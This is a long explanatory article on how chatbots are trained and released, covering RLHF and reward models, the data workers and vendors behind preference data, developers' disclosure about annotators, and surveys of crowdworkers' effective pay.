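# How language models are built and deployed: what research shows about data work, release decisions, deployment and effects

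## How a language model is built, released and used

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each piece that might come next. Repeatedly picking a piece, adding it to the end and running the program again produces longer text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are commercial products built around such models. Users rarely see the people who wrote and judged the data behind a product's answers, or the developer's decisions about who could use the model, in what form and under what rules. Researchers study both, along with the models' effects on users, jobs and public life. They use "deployment" to mean offering a model to users or running it inside the company that made it.

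### From web text to a chatbot

A developer first gathers text from web crawls such as Common Crawl or curated collections such as The Pile, filters it, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The training procedure compares these with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. After trillions of tokens, the model can reproduce grammar, facts and styles, along with a good deal of nonsense.

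*Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the British privacy charity Privacy International, places the human labour in the two stages that follow, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is broadly right, but human labour can also enter at other points. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025), citing a Time magazine investigation, reports that Kenyan employees of the outsourcing firm Sama read and classified disturbing material to train ChatGPT's systems. Labels like theirs can train filters that run alongside a chatbot or clean the text for the next round of pretraining. Researchers call these employees data workers, a term for anyone who is paid to write, label, rank or check data to train or test an AI system.

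A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. So data workers write sample prompts and the answers a good assistant would give, and the developer trains the model on these with the same next-token procedure. This is called supervised fine-tuning. Writing good answers is slow. Choosing the better of two answers is usually quicker, and people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written.

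### One comparison, from worker to model

La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* reproduces the general instructions that Outlier, a platform owned by the data firm Scale AI, gives its workers. The worker reads the history of a conversation, evaluates two models' answers to the same prompt, decides which is better, and explains why. A Spanish mathematician who does this work told the newspaper that he gets a topic and writes a prompt on it. The model returns two answers, at least one of which must contain an error. He marks each against the project's criteria, which cover instruction-following, factual accuracy, register and formatting, and then picks the better one. Prompts collected under the error rule are a poor sample of what ordinary users ask, because they come from cases where the model fails.

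The worker in this role is an annotator, and the result is a preference comparison: a prompt, answer A, answer B, and a record of which one the annotator judged better. The developer uses a large pile of these to train a second model, the reward model. It is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer changed, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. Call the rewards for the two answers rA and rB. A formula turns them into a prediction of the annotator's choice:

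P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952 to rank things that people can only compare in pairs. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.000 and answer B at 0.614. The gap is 1.386, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(-1.386)) = 1 / 1.25, or 80%. If the annotator did prefer A, training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, training pushes four times as strongly to narrow the gap, because the reward model had given that outcome only a 20% chance.

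The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding ten to both changes no prediction, so a reward of 2.000 means nothing by itself. The formula also doesn't represent why annotators disagree. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer A and 20 firmly prefer B, the best-fitting gap is 1.386. The gap is the same if all 100 are unsure and each would pick A four times out of five. A minority with settled, different tastes therefore has the same effect on the rewards as noise, which is one reason it matters who the annotators are.

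The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without it, training tends to find answers that score well but read badly, because the reward model saw nothing like them among the comparisons. The mathematician's choice has only a slight effect on the scores by this point, but it influences answers to prompts he never saw. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but still uses the Bradley-Terry formula. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) points out that developers also use human judgements to test trained models, by having people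 rank or rate outputs.

### Professionals who write the tests

Language models turned out to be easier to train for software than for most office work. A program can check whether code compiles and prints the right output, so a model can improve by trial and error without an annotator. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that AI companies have therefore paid professionals to write tests for such work.

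A former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya in that feature, found the work through Mercor, a data vendor, after automation had reduced her work in content marketing. She joined a project in which several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, the ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for what made that answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning.

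A good list of criteria is valuable because a grader (often another language model) can use it to score any number of new attempts at the same task, whereas a comparison covers only one pair of answers. The developer can then use the score as a reward. The work is similar in medicine. Cardiologists on Outlier devise complicated cardiac cases, review reports written by an AI system, and rank its answers, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which cites an essay by Julian Posada, who studies data work at Yale.

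Privacy International, using examples from 2023 and 2024, described expert labelling as a niche. By late 2026, experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Mercor valued itself at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). One platform's share and one company's valuation are weak evidence about the whole industry, and non-expert work continues. Infobae reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These are advertised maximums, so workers may earn less.

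### Who works for whom

A developer seldom employs the person who makes the comparison. It usually buys the work from a data vendor, a firm that supplies data work to AI companies. The vendor uses its own staff, hires a subcontractor or posts the job on a platform where workers can take it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying, in a passage on Claude 3, that it works with "several data work platforms which are responsible for engaging and managing data workers".

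The worker's situation depends a good deal on whether the work comes through an outsourcing firm or a crowdwork platform. Pidoux and colleagues distinguish business process outsourcing firms, the industry that also runs call centres, where people work under human supervisors, from crowdwork platforms, which split the work into small tasks, offer them online and leave much of the managing to algorithms. According to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a platform worker is usually an independent contractor who is paid by the task, and only if the client approves the result. Technology companies in richer countries send much of this work to poorer ones, where companies, call centres or start-ups recruit some of the workers but most go through the global platforms, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026).

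Silva, writing for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, reviewed press reports, union statements and company publications and found at least 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The count leaves out suppliers that no public source mentions, so the real number is probably higher.

With so many companies involved, workers can easily lose track of who they are working for. Privacy International, citing a 2023 investigation by The Verge, reports that Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it, and that neither company's website mentioned the other. Their projects had names like "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst". Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". Microsoft's own crowdwork platform connects to vendors such as Appen and Clickworker, so a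 person who signed up with one company may be doing tasks on another's system. Contracts can also limit what workers disclose. A communications specialist who described her work in bianet's *Humans in the machine* withheld her real name because of the confidentiality clauses she had signed.

Some of this secrecy has an ordinary commercial reason, which is that a rival who sees a batch of tasks can tell what a developer is trying to improve. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google cut its ties with the firm, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's priorities. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a more critical explanation, in which outsourcing lets AI producers avoid any responsibility for managing, supervising and setting the wages of people whose work they benefit from. Both explanations can be true, but the commercial one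 seems better at explaining why developers hide the tasks than why Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they used.

A developer can influence data work even when it does not formally employ the workers. In the cases Silva found, a single client accounted for between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, a year after American workers on the project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said that it wanted efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing does not prove that Google ended the contract because of the pay rise, but its decision plainly affected the workers, whoever employed them.

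The chain makes it hard for researchers to draw a random sample of data workers, because nobody has a list of them. Pidoux and colleagues therefore built their map of the African industry with members of the African Content Moderators Union, who pooled what they knew about the companies. Together they found 17 major firms active in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Any firm that was unknown to the members and absent from the public record would be missing from the map.

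### Forms of access

Once a model is built, its developer can keep it for internal use. Employees use it to write code, run experiments or produce data for the next model, and outsiders learn of this only if the company tells them. Often the developer then gives access to a limited group of testers, such as outside specialists or selected customers, usually under a contract.

Most people know language models through a product, such as a chat window or an assistant inside other software. The developer runs the model on computers it controls, so it can keep records of use, block requests, suspend accounts and replace the model with a different version overnight. A study of a chatbot in March may therefore describe a system that no longer exists by June. Developers also offer models through a programming interface, or API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text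 back. The developer can still cut a customer off, but it may know little about the people who use that customer's app.

A developer gives up more control by letting anyone download a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Such a model is called open-weight, even if its data and training code stay private. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, retrain it or remove its refusals, and the developer cannot see this or recall the copies. Many people nonetheless use open-weight models through another company's website, in which case that company holds the records of their use.

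A developer can combine these forms of release. In a staged release, it moves through them in steps and watches what happens in between. With structured access, the developer keeps the model behind an interface it controls, so it can monitor, limit or withdraw use. A deployment protocol is the set of rules a developer follows on testing, access, monitoring and withdrawal.

### Where the theme got its name

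A workshop series on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) brought together topics as different as pay on annotation platforms and decisions about model weights. It began on 16 December 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Usman Anwar, David Krueger, Samuel Bowman and nine co-organisers wanted researchers to address risks starting early in development, and they invited work from philosophy, law and policy, according to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023).

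In SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024), the organisers asked for analysis of how language models are developed and deployed, "including crowdwork, deployment protocols, and societal impacts from deployment". SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2025) repeats this wording and cites two works on each topic. For crowdwork, it cites "Beyond Fair Pay", on the ethics of hiring annotators for language research, and "The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America". For deployment protocols, it cites "The Gradient of Generative AI Release" and "Structured access". For societal impacts, it cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models", which both came out before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and so could not draw on records of mass use. The call lists effects on jobs, which also result from deployment, under a separate sociotechnical track for work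 from disciplines such as philosophy, law and policy.

### Kinds of evidence

Work on these subjects comes from sociologists, economists, lawyers, computer scientists and the companies themselves, and their methods answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Developers' documents, including system cards (published reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) | What does the company state about its data workers, tests and rules? |
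| Surveys of data workers | What pay, hours and conditions do the people who respond report? |
| Interviews, fieldwork and court cases | How does the work go from day to day, and what do the parties to a dispute claim? |
| Experiments on annotation | Do different pay, instructions or annotators produce different data? |
| Theory and argument | On what assumptions does wider access do more good than harm? |
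| Case histories | What did a developer decide about one model, in what order and for what stated reasons? |
| Technical measurement | What can people make an open-weight model do after they download it? |
| Comparison of rules with conduct | Did the developer follow its own deployment protocol? |
| Usage records and adoption surveys | Who uses these systems, how often and for what? |
| Controlled trials | Does using a model change what the people in the trial do, learn or feel? |
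| Population data | Have jobs, wages or output moved differently where people use AI more? |

Much of this research is subject to selection bias, in which the people or cases a researcher can observe differ systematically from the rest, because vendors and confidentiality clauses hide the workforce. Some researchers respond by combining methods. Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, combined interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, with analyses of web traffic and of the instructions that annotators receive. For the research behind La Nación's article, 35 Outlier workers in 12 European countries shared their computers' network traffic so that the researchers could examine what access the platform had to their machines. Traffic logs do not depend on a worker's memory or candour, but these came from only 35 people who agreed to share them, on a platform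 with more than 900,000 registered experts.

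## What developers disclose about the people who label their data

The fullest public accounts of the people who label data for chatbots date from spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper on training a language model with human preferences, and both papers described their annotators at some length. Developers have mostly not published the same details for newer models.

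### Two papers from 2022

An OpenAI paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and a direct forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' documents by Ilias Chalkidis of the University of Copenhagen, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, found through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked some answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recounts that OpenAI tended to reject people who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time, though this was a soft cutoff. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded.

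The labellers who were hired scored each answer from 1 to 7, marked problems such as harmful advice or sexual content, and then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each pair in a ranking counts as one comparison, so ranking K answers without ties gives K(K - 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. OpenAI's customers wrote about 41,000 of the roughly 51,000 prompts. OpenAI also published its guidelines for labellers and disclosed that they put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

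Only 19 labellers answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds, so each person accounts for about five percentage points in the results. About half were men, three-quarters were under 35 and 90% had a degree. Around half identified as Southeast Asian, and 17% were American. Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to how often people in general would agree, because OpenAI had turned away many candidates whose judgements differed from those of its researchers.

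At Anthropic, Yuntao Bai and colleagues hired American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had "master" status, which Amazon gives to workers with a strong record, and later added people from Upwork. Each worker chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and picked the more helpful one. In separate sessions, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic published the resulting comparisons, roughly 160,000 in total, while OpenAI never released the ones it collected for InstructGPT.

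Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They banned a few workers for very poor work but didn't filter anyone by agreement. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They later found that their own judgements matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. The workers were not representative even of the United States, as 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree.

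### What later documents leave out

Chalkidis checked the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, including who chose the training objectives, how the developer hired and prepared its annotators, and how much data they produced. Each answer got a grade from 0, for no information, to 4, for a complete account by the standards of open science. GPT, Claude and Llama all had high grades for early versions and much lower ones later. Gemini, Gemma and Qwen never had high grades. On hiring and preparation, the later record is thin:

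| Documents | What the developer disclosed about its annotators |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Nothing beyond the InstructGPT account |
| Claude 3 and Claude 4 | It works with several data work platforms, whose workers compare, evaluate and attack model outputs |
| Gemini 1 | It considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects, and follows in-house practices based on an industry body's guidelines |
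| Llama 2 | It tested the reading, writing and judgement of people who wrote sample answers |
| Gemma and Qwen | Nothing |

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, many times more than OpenAI or Anthropic had described. It did not report how many annotators it used or what their backgrounds were.

Commercial secrecy probably accounts for some of this, but Chalkidis suggests other reasons too. Developers now fill their reports with benchmark results and new capabilities, and they may have little new to report about human feedback. They have also replaced much of that feedback with judgements from other models, so they have fewer people to describe. Meta acknowledged that models had generated most of the data it used to train Llama 3 after pretraining. The switch to models can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic repeated its statement about data work platforms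 for Claude 4, and data vendors have kept growing.

The grades measure only what an outsider can learn. A developer that publishes nothing may still have chosen its annotators carefully and paid them well. The grades come from one person's reading of documents up to GPT-5 in August 2025.

### Why the selection rule matters

It would be easy to treat the missing details as a matter for specialists. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, gives a good reason not to. Developers rarely make clear what an annotator's judgement is supposed to be, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities:

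- *Extension.* Annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. A developer should pick people who reproduce its judgements and drop those who diverge too much. It can overrule any answer it dislikes.
- *Evidence.* Annotators help the developer find something out. If it wants to know whether a medical answer is correct, it should hire people with medical knowledge. If it wants to know what a community finds offensive, it needs a representative group, or people who are unusually good at reading that community.
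- *Authority.* Annotators have some right to settle how the system behaves, much as a small legislature would. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative selection from the population, and a developer that has agreed to be bound by the result.

The same comparisons mean different things depending on how the developer chose the people who made them. Suppose again that 80 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and 20 firmly prefer B. A developer that wants annotators to extend its own views can treat the 20 as mistaken. If it is studying community standards, the 80–20 split is the finding, and recording only a win for A loses information. If the annotators have authority, the developer needs a fair rule for settling the dispute. Majority vote is the usual candidate, but some philosophers doubt that it binds the losers.

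Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and their screening fits that aim. Coyne places Anthropic's paper under "evidence", because Bai and colleagues left the judgements to the workers. The fit is imperfect because Anthropic ran a Slack channel where workers could discuss hard cases. Coyne thinks this diluted their independent judgement, though it may have been necessary in practice. Coyne's example of "authority" is "jury learning", a 2022 method in which a developer models each annotator separately and chooses which groups will decide a classifier's output, and in what proportion.

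A developer that selects annotators for agreement with its own staff can't coherently claim authority for them, because that claim depends on their independence. Coyne worries that a company might do this anyway and present a model's behaviour as the public's choice, which would shift responsibility for harm away from the people who made the decisions. Outsiders can only detect this if they can see how the company selected annotators, what instructions it gave them and how it combined their answers, and developers largely stopped disclosing such details after 2022.

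Vague instructions cause a related problem. OpenAI asked its labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious worker could read that as a request to apply company policy, personal opinion or the community's standards. Coyne suggests that a mix of these readings may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. That is plausible, but nobody can test it from a published agreement rate alone.

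### How academic papers compare

University researchers have less commercial reason to hide their annotators, so their papers show roughly how much is normally disclosed when secrecy isn't the main obstacle. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched for 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", in the titles and abstracts of papers from 2018 to 2025 in the main conferences and journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Of the 1,995 papers they found, 1,603 contained human annotation they could analyse. They counted 2,667 annotation tasks in these papers, treating each task separately because one paper may use students to build a dataset and crowdworkers to judge a model.

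Reading all of these by hand would have cost too much, so they had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fill in a form with 26 categories for each task. They checked the model against forms that 12 academics had already filled in for 72 tasks from 41 other papers. At least two academics worked on each paper and settled their disagreements. The academics found the form hard to fill in, and agreed with each other on 79.2% of entries before discussion. The model agreed with the settled answers on 79.9%, which makes it about as reliable as one academic.

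For each task t, Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated a reporting score:

score(t) = |R_t| / |A_t|

Here A_t is the set of details that apply to the task, R_t is the subset the paper reports, and the bars mean the number of items in each set. Agreement between annotators, for example, doesn't apply when there is only one annotator. On subjective topics such as hate speech, A_t also includes five personal characteristics, among them age, gender and political orientation. If 12 details apply to an ordinary task and a paper reports 6, the score is 0.50. If the topic were hate speech, the same 6 would give a score of 6/17, or 0.35.

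Disclosure rates for individual details varied widely. The table's figures for pay, gender and age are sums of counts in the paper's appendix.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Whether annotators received pay | 55.9% |
| Usable annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
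| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |
| Gender | 6.2% |
| Age | 5.4% |

The high figure for expertise overstates how much papers disclose. It includes 1,061 tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge, and a level of expertise appears for only 47% of all tasks. The pay figure counts 1,491 tasks as reported, but the model classed 360 of these as unpaid, as it was instructed to do whenever authors labelled their own data. Papers gave an actual amount or rate for only 744 tasks, or 28% of all tasks.

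The model was also least reliable on some of the most commonly reported details. It matched the settled answer only 59% of the time on recruitment and 53% on expertise, compared with 81% on pay. Many of those mismatches may concern which group the annotators belonged to rather than whether the paper mentioned them, so the reporting rates could be more reliable than these figures suggest. But searching for annotation terms favours papers that emphasise their annotation, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that the rates may be too high for the field as a whole. They also don't assume that a practice was absent because a paper didn't report it. Some of the 81% of tasks with no reported training surely did involve training.

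In 2022 the ACL community introduced a responsible research checklist that prompts authors to consider their data, their annotators and the ethics of both. Papers became more open, with the share of tasks that had some information on pay rising from 37.5% in 2018–2021 to 63.3% in 2022–2025. But reporting scores had already been climbing before the checklist. To separate its effect from that trend, Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted the earlier trend and tested whether scores jumped in 2022 or their rate of increase changed afterwards. They found a modest step up, no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and slower progress afterwards.

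The habits the checklist calls for may already have been spreading before it was introduced. NeurIPS had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, which makes it harder to separate the years before and after. With only four years in each period, the analysis can't establish what would have happened without the checklist, but it offers little evidence that a form will fix the problem.

Papers also gave less detail when people judged a model's output than when they built a dataset, and the gap lasted throughout the period. This is awkward because authors often rely on such judgements to claim that their model is better than another.

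### Risks that ethics review can miss

"Beyond Fair Pay", a 2021 paper by Boaz Shmueli and colleagues that SoLaR's organisers cite on crowdwork, is about harms that remain even when pay is good. American universities review research on human subjects under federal rules, which define a human subject, roughly, as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. Researchers can easily conclude that labellers don't meet this definition, because when a worker marks a sentence positive or negative, the information seems to be about the sentence.

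Shmueli and colleagues argue that the people who wrote the rules didn't anticipate online crowdwork. A worker who rates jokes for offensiveness reveals something about their own views, and a worker who writes a story for a dataset may put personal details in it. Reading abuse all day can cause psychological harm. A researcher who never meets the workers may unknowingly recruit minors or other vulnerable people, may publish data that makes someone identifiable, or may design a task with game-like rewards that encourage compulsive work. None of these risks would show in a reported hourly rate. Shmueli and colleagues recommend that researchers assess each task against the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice in the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement on research ethics.

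### Scoring companies on disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in 2023, scores companies on what they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In the first edition, seven indicators covered data labour: whether the developer used it and for what, who employed the workers, where they lived, what they earned, what instructions they got, what protections they had, and which outside firms took part. Others covered the model's impact after release, such as which sectors and countries used it. The ten companies scored earned on average 17% of the labour points and 11% of the impact points.

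Companies earn points only for disclosure, so one that published a very low wage would still earn the wage point. The average total rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. Dias (2026) notes in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that the identity of the vendors remains one of the gaps in disclosure.

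### What workers sign

Vendors' contracts and job advertisements are often easier to find than developers' accounts, because workers have to read them. Posada compared the terms of two Scale AI platforms, Outlier and Remotasks, where many people in poorer countries labelled images. Outlier's terms allow it to hold back pay while it investigates a task. If it decides a worker broke the rules, it can withhold "some or all amounts accrued", according to Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*. It can also close an account "immediately without prior notice for any reason". Posada found that this text appeared word for word in Remotasks' 2021 terms, Infobae reports.

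The platform apparently kept the same powers when it began recruiting specialists at higher advertised rates. A cardiologist may see a much higher rate than someone who drew boxes around cars in 2021, but has no firmer promise of payment. Terms like these set out what a platform may do, but not how often it does it.

According to Silva, Intercept Brasil found in 2024 that the terms of a crowdwork platform used by Google required workers to give up the right to collective legal action. A worker who is owed $50 will seldom sue alone, so such a waiver can keep small claims out of court.

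Job advertisements describe the tasks and state the pay, but many don't identify the client, and neither do the project names on Remotasks. Dias found an advertisement on the platform of Telus, a data vendor, that offered Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage.

The large cloud companies also set conditions for vendors. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends several data work firms, and its promotional material describes checks on their cybersecurity and on whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that the screening covers labour conditions. Amazon replied that its supply chain standards apply to all its suppliers and require safe conditions and respectful treatment.

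### Stated pay rules

Anthropic told the news agency AFP in October 2025 that data labellers on its projects must be paid at least $16 an hour, according to Rojas in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. It also requires subcontractors to follow rules on the wellbeing of people who handle sensitive content. That minimum was more than twice the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 and slightly below California's $16.50.

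The other companies were less specific. OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules for subcontractors on fair compensation, safety and workers' rights, and acts on breaches. Google said it imposes a code of conduct and carries out regular audits. It also said that GlobalLogic, a subcontractor on its Gemini models, is responsible for its own employees' conditions. Google's statements are compatible, but they may leave workers unsure which company could resolve a complaint.

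Vendors tend to promise the local minimum wage. Appen told Silva that its new rates ensure every contributor earns at least the equivalent of that wage, and Scale AI said it has guardrails to ensure the same. Fairwork, a research project that rates digital platforms using documents, worker surveys and interviews with management, had assessed four of the 30 vendors on Silva's list. All four scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas", and Appen said it had introduced its new rates since the evaluation. Microsoft, a large buyer of data work, identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers in a human rights assessment of its AI supply chain.

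What workers earn under a pay floor also depends on which hours it covers. Suppose a worker spends 30 hours on tasks at $16 an hour and another 10 hours on unpaid training, qualification tests and waiting for work. The worker earns $480 for 40 hours, or $12 an hour, even though the vendor has complied with a $16 floor that covers only time on tasks. Rojas's report does not specify whether Anthropic's floor covers time spent on training, tests and waiting.

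## Surveys of data workers' pay and hours

Researchers account for unpaid time by calculating an effective hourly wage, which is earnings divided by all hours worked, including time spent waiting, searching and training. Platforms rarely publish data this detailed, so researchers have to ask workers about their hours or record those hours directly.

### Counting people nobody has listed

Researchers have no list of data workers from which to draw a random sample, and official records don't provide one. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023), a report on online gig work, gives several reasons. National statisticians seldom measure gig work, and may group the people who do it with day labourers or the self-employed. A gig worker's tax return can look much like anyone else's. The client may be in another country, which national statistics don't cover, and platforms treat their figures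 as commercially sensitive.

Researchers recruit data workers through unions, chat groups or the platforms themselves rather than at random. In a random sample of 160 people, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. No such margin applies to answers from people who chose to click on a social media link, because they aren't a random sample, and recruiting twice as many in the same way wouldn't fix that.

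The World Bank's estimate of 154 million to 435 million online gig workers is the closest figure to a global count of data workers. Casilli (2023), a sociologist who studies data work, notes in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that the estimate covers freelancing as well as micro-tasks. It includes freelance translators and web designers but excludes employees who label images in an outsourcing firm's office.

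The two ends of the range also come from different methods. For the lower estimate, the World Bank collected the number of registered users from platforms' websites and other public sources, and used web traffic to estimate the number for the 40% of platforms where it found no figure. It then divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms each worker used. For the upper estimate, it ran an online survey in 17 countries and extrapolated from 7,015 complete responses, 956 of them from online gig workers. This gave 132.5 million people for whom gig work is a main activity, and adding everyone who does it on the side brought the total to 435 million. That total includes people who do gig work for less than ten hours a week and get less than a quarter of their income from it.

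The number of registered accounts is also a poor measure of how many people work. An earlier study by Otto Kässi and colleagues, which the World Bank cites, estimated 163 million registered accounts but only 14 million active workers. Estimating the number of data workers from any of these totals would require knowing what share of gig work is data work, which the World Bank doesn't estimate.

### Unpaid time in the logs of Mechanical Turk

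Before chatbots, much of the research on crowdwork was about Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post small tasks at a fixed price. Earlier estimates of pay there relied mostly on workers' memories. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used records from a browser plugin that workers had installed to see which tasks paid well. The plugin logged when each worker accepted a task and when they submitted or returned it. It recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017.

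Turning these times into a wage is difficult because workers often accept several tasks at once to stop others from taking them. Suppose a worker accepts two tasks at 9:00, submits one at 9:03 and the other at 9:06, then accepts a third task 40 seconds later and submits it at 9:10. Each task pays 10 cents. Adding up the three task times gives 12 minutes 20 seconds, or $1.46 an hour, but counts the first three minutes twice. Merging the overlapping tasks gives 9 minutes 20 seconds, or $1.93 an hour, but leaves out the 40 seconds spent finding the third task.

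Hara and colleagues therefore also grouped tasks into a single working session if the gap between them was under a minute. The wage for a session is

session wage = total rewards / (last submission time - first acceptance time)

which in this example is 30 cents for ten minutes, or $1.80 an hour. On the real logs, the median worker earned $1.77 an hour when the researchers added up task times, $2.11 when they merged overlaps, and $1.99 when they also counted short gaps. By the first of these measures, only about 4% of workers averaged more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

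The biggest loss came from tasks that workers started but returned unpaid, perhaps because the instructions were unclear or the page was broken. These made up 13% of tasks but 32% of recorded task time. The 32% may be too high. Half of the returned tasks lasted less than 30 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so a few very long ones account for much of the time, and workers may have simply left some of those pages open. The researchers removed the longest and shortest 5% of submitted tasks to deal with this problem, but they kept all the returned ones.

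Clients rejected fewer than 1% of the tasks whose outcome the plugin recorded. Short gaps between tasks also mattered little, though the method leaves out longer searches for tasks because any gap of more than a minute ends the session. Hara and colleagues write that the median would be $3.18 an hour without unpaid work, but that figure is a median across groups of tasks and isn't directly comparable with the $1.77 for the median worker.

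A few large clients were partly responsible for low pay. The average client paid $11.58 an hour, but low-paying clients posted far more tasks, and one client posted more than 400,000. Typing up data from images or documents paid especially badly.

The workers chose to install the plugin, and the most experienced may not have needed it. The median worker had only about six hours of recorded work, so the study's typical wage largely reflects people who had barely tried the platform or rarely used the plugin.

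Later research on Mechanical Turk also found a good deal of unpaid time. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) reports that Toxtli and colleagues built a plugin to measure it and found that workers spent nearly a third of their time on tasks that usually go unseen. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a study in which the median wage fell from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour once researchers counted such work. These figures cover one platform and mostly date from before developers began buying preference comparisons on a large scale, so they are a poor guide to what chatbot trainers earn now.

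### The American survey

Two organisations that campaign for tech workers, the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, gives the results. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

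Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they got paid when no tasks were available.

A worker on $15 an hour for 29 hours earns $435 a week. To find the effective hourly wage, divide this by paid and unpaid hours together:

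| Unpaid waiting per week | Total hours | Effective hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | $15.00 |
| 3 hours | 32 | $13.59 |
| 8 hours | 37 | $11.76 |

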